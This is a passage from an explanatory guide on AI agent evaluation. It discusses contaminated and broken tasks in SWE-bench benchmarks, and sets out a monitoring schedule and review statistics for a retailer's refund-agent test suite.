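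The second problem was that some of the tasks and their solutions were in the models' training data. This makes flawed tests worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that rejects every other correct fix. A higher score among the top models could therefore reflect more memorization. A score of 30% would still be good evidence that a model is weak.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited these tasks too, judged about 30% of them to be broken, and withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. If broken tasks were impossible to pass, no model could have scored above about 70%, so models must have passed some of them, perhaps because the tests were too lax.

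SWE-bench Verified drew all its tasks from the history of public software projects, while SWE-bench Pro used both public and private projects. Tasks from public projects take little work to build, but they can easily end up in models' training data. A retailer's private suite of refund tasks is less exposed to this risk, though the tasks may still leak if the retailer sends them to an agent's developer to explain why the agent failed.

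### When to recheck the refund suite

Chowdhury and Kumar, in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, recommend testing AI products both before release and in production. Suppose the retailer's agent has started work. A reasonable schedule would be:

| When | What the retailer does | What should prompt action |
|---|---|---|
| All the time | Sends a random 2% of requests to clerks instead of the agent | The clerks' results become better value than the agent's |
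| Every week | Has a senior clerk review 50 random requests that the agent settled 60 days earlier | Any serious error of a kind that the suite doesn't include |
| Every month | Compares the mix of requests with the suite's weights | The reweighted error rate crosses 5% |
| Every quarter | Compares the error rate in the reviews with the one the suite predicted | The gap grows by more than 2 points |
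| After any change to the model, scaffold, scorer or returns policy | Reruns the suite, and checks the scorer against people | The suite and the next month's reviews move in different directions |
| Every year | Replaces a third of the tasks with recent requests, and runs the current agent on both the old and the new ones | The agent does much better on the old tasks |

The retailer sends 2% of requests to clerks because METR found from experience that once everybody relies on AI, it is hard to find out what would have happened without it. The retailer also keeps a few clerks in practice.

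Fifty reviews a week add up to 650 a quarter. With an error rate of about 4%, the standard error is 0.8 points, so the retailer would probably notice a 2-point rise within a quarter. It would need more than two years of reviews to confirm a half-point rise.

When the suite and the reviews disagree, the retailer should first look at the individual requests. If the agent fails on a new kind of request, such as requests about orders from a marketplace the retailer has just joined, adding those to the suite may be enough. If the suite is consistently off by 3 points in the same direction, the retailer can correct for it. If the gap varies with no pattern, the retailer should stop using the suite to approve updates and test each update on a small share of real requests, with a clerk checking the agent's decisions.
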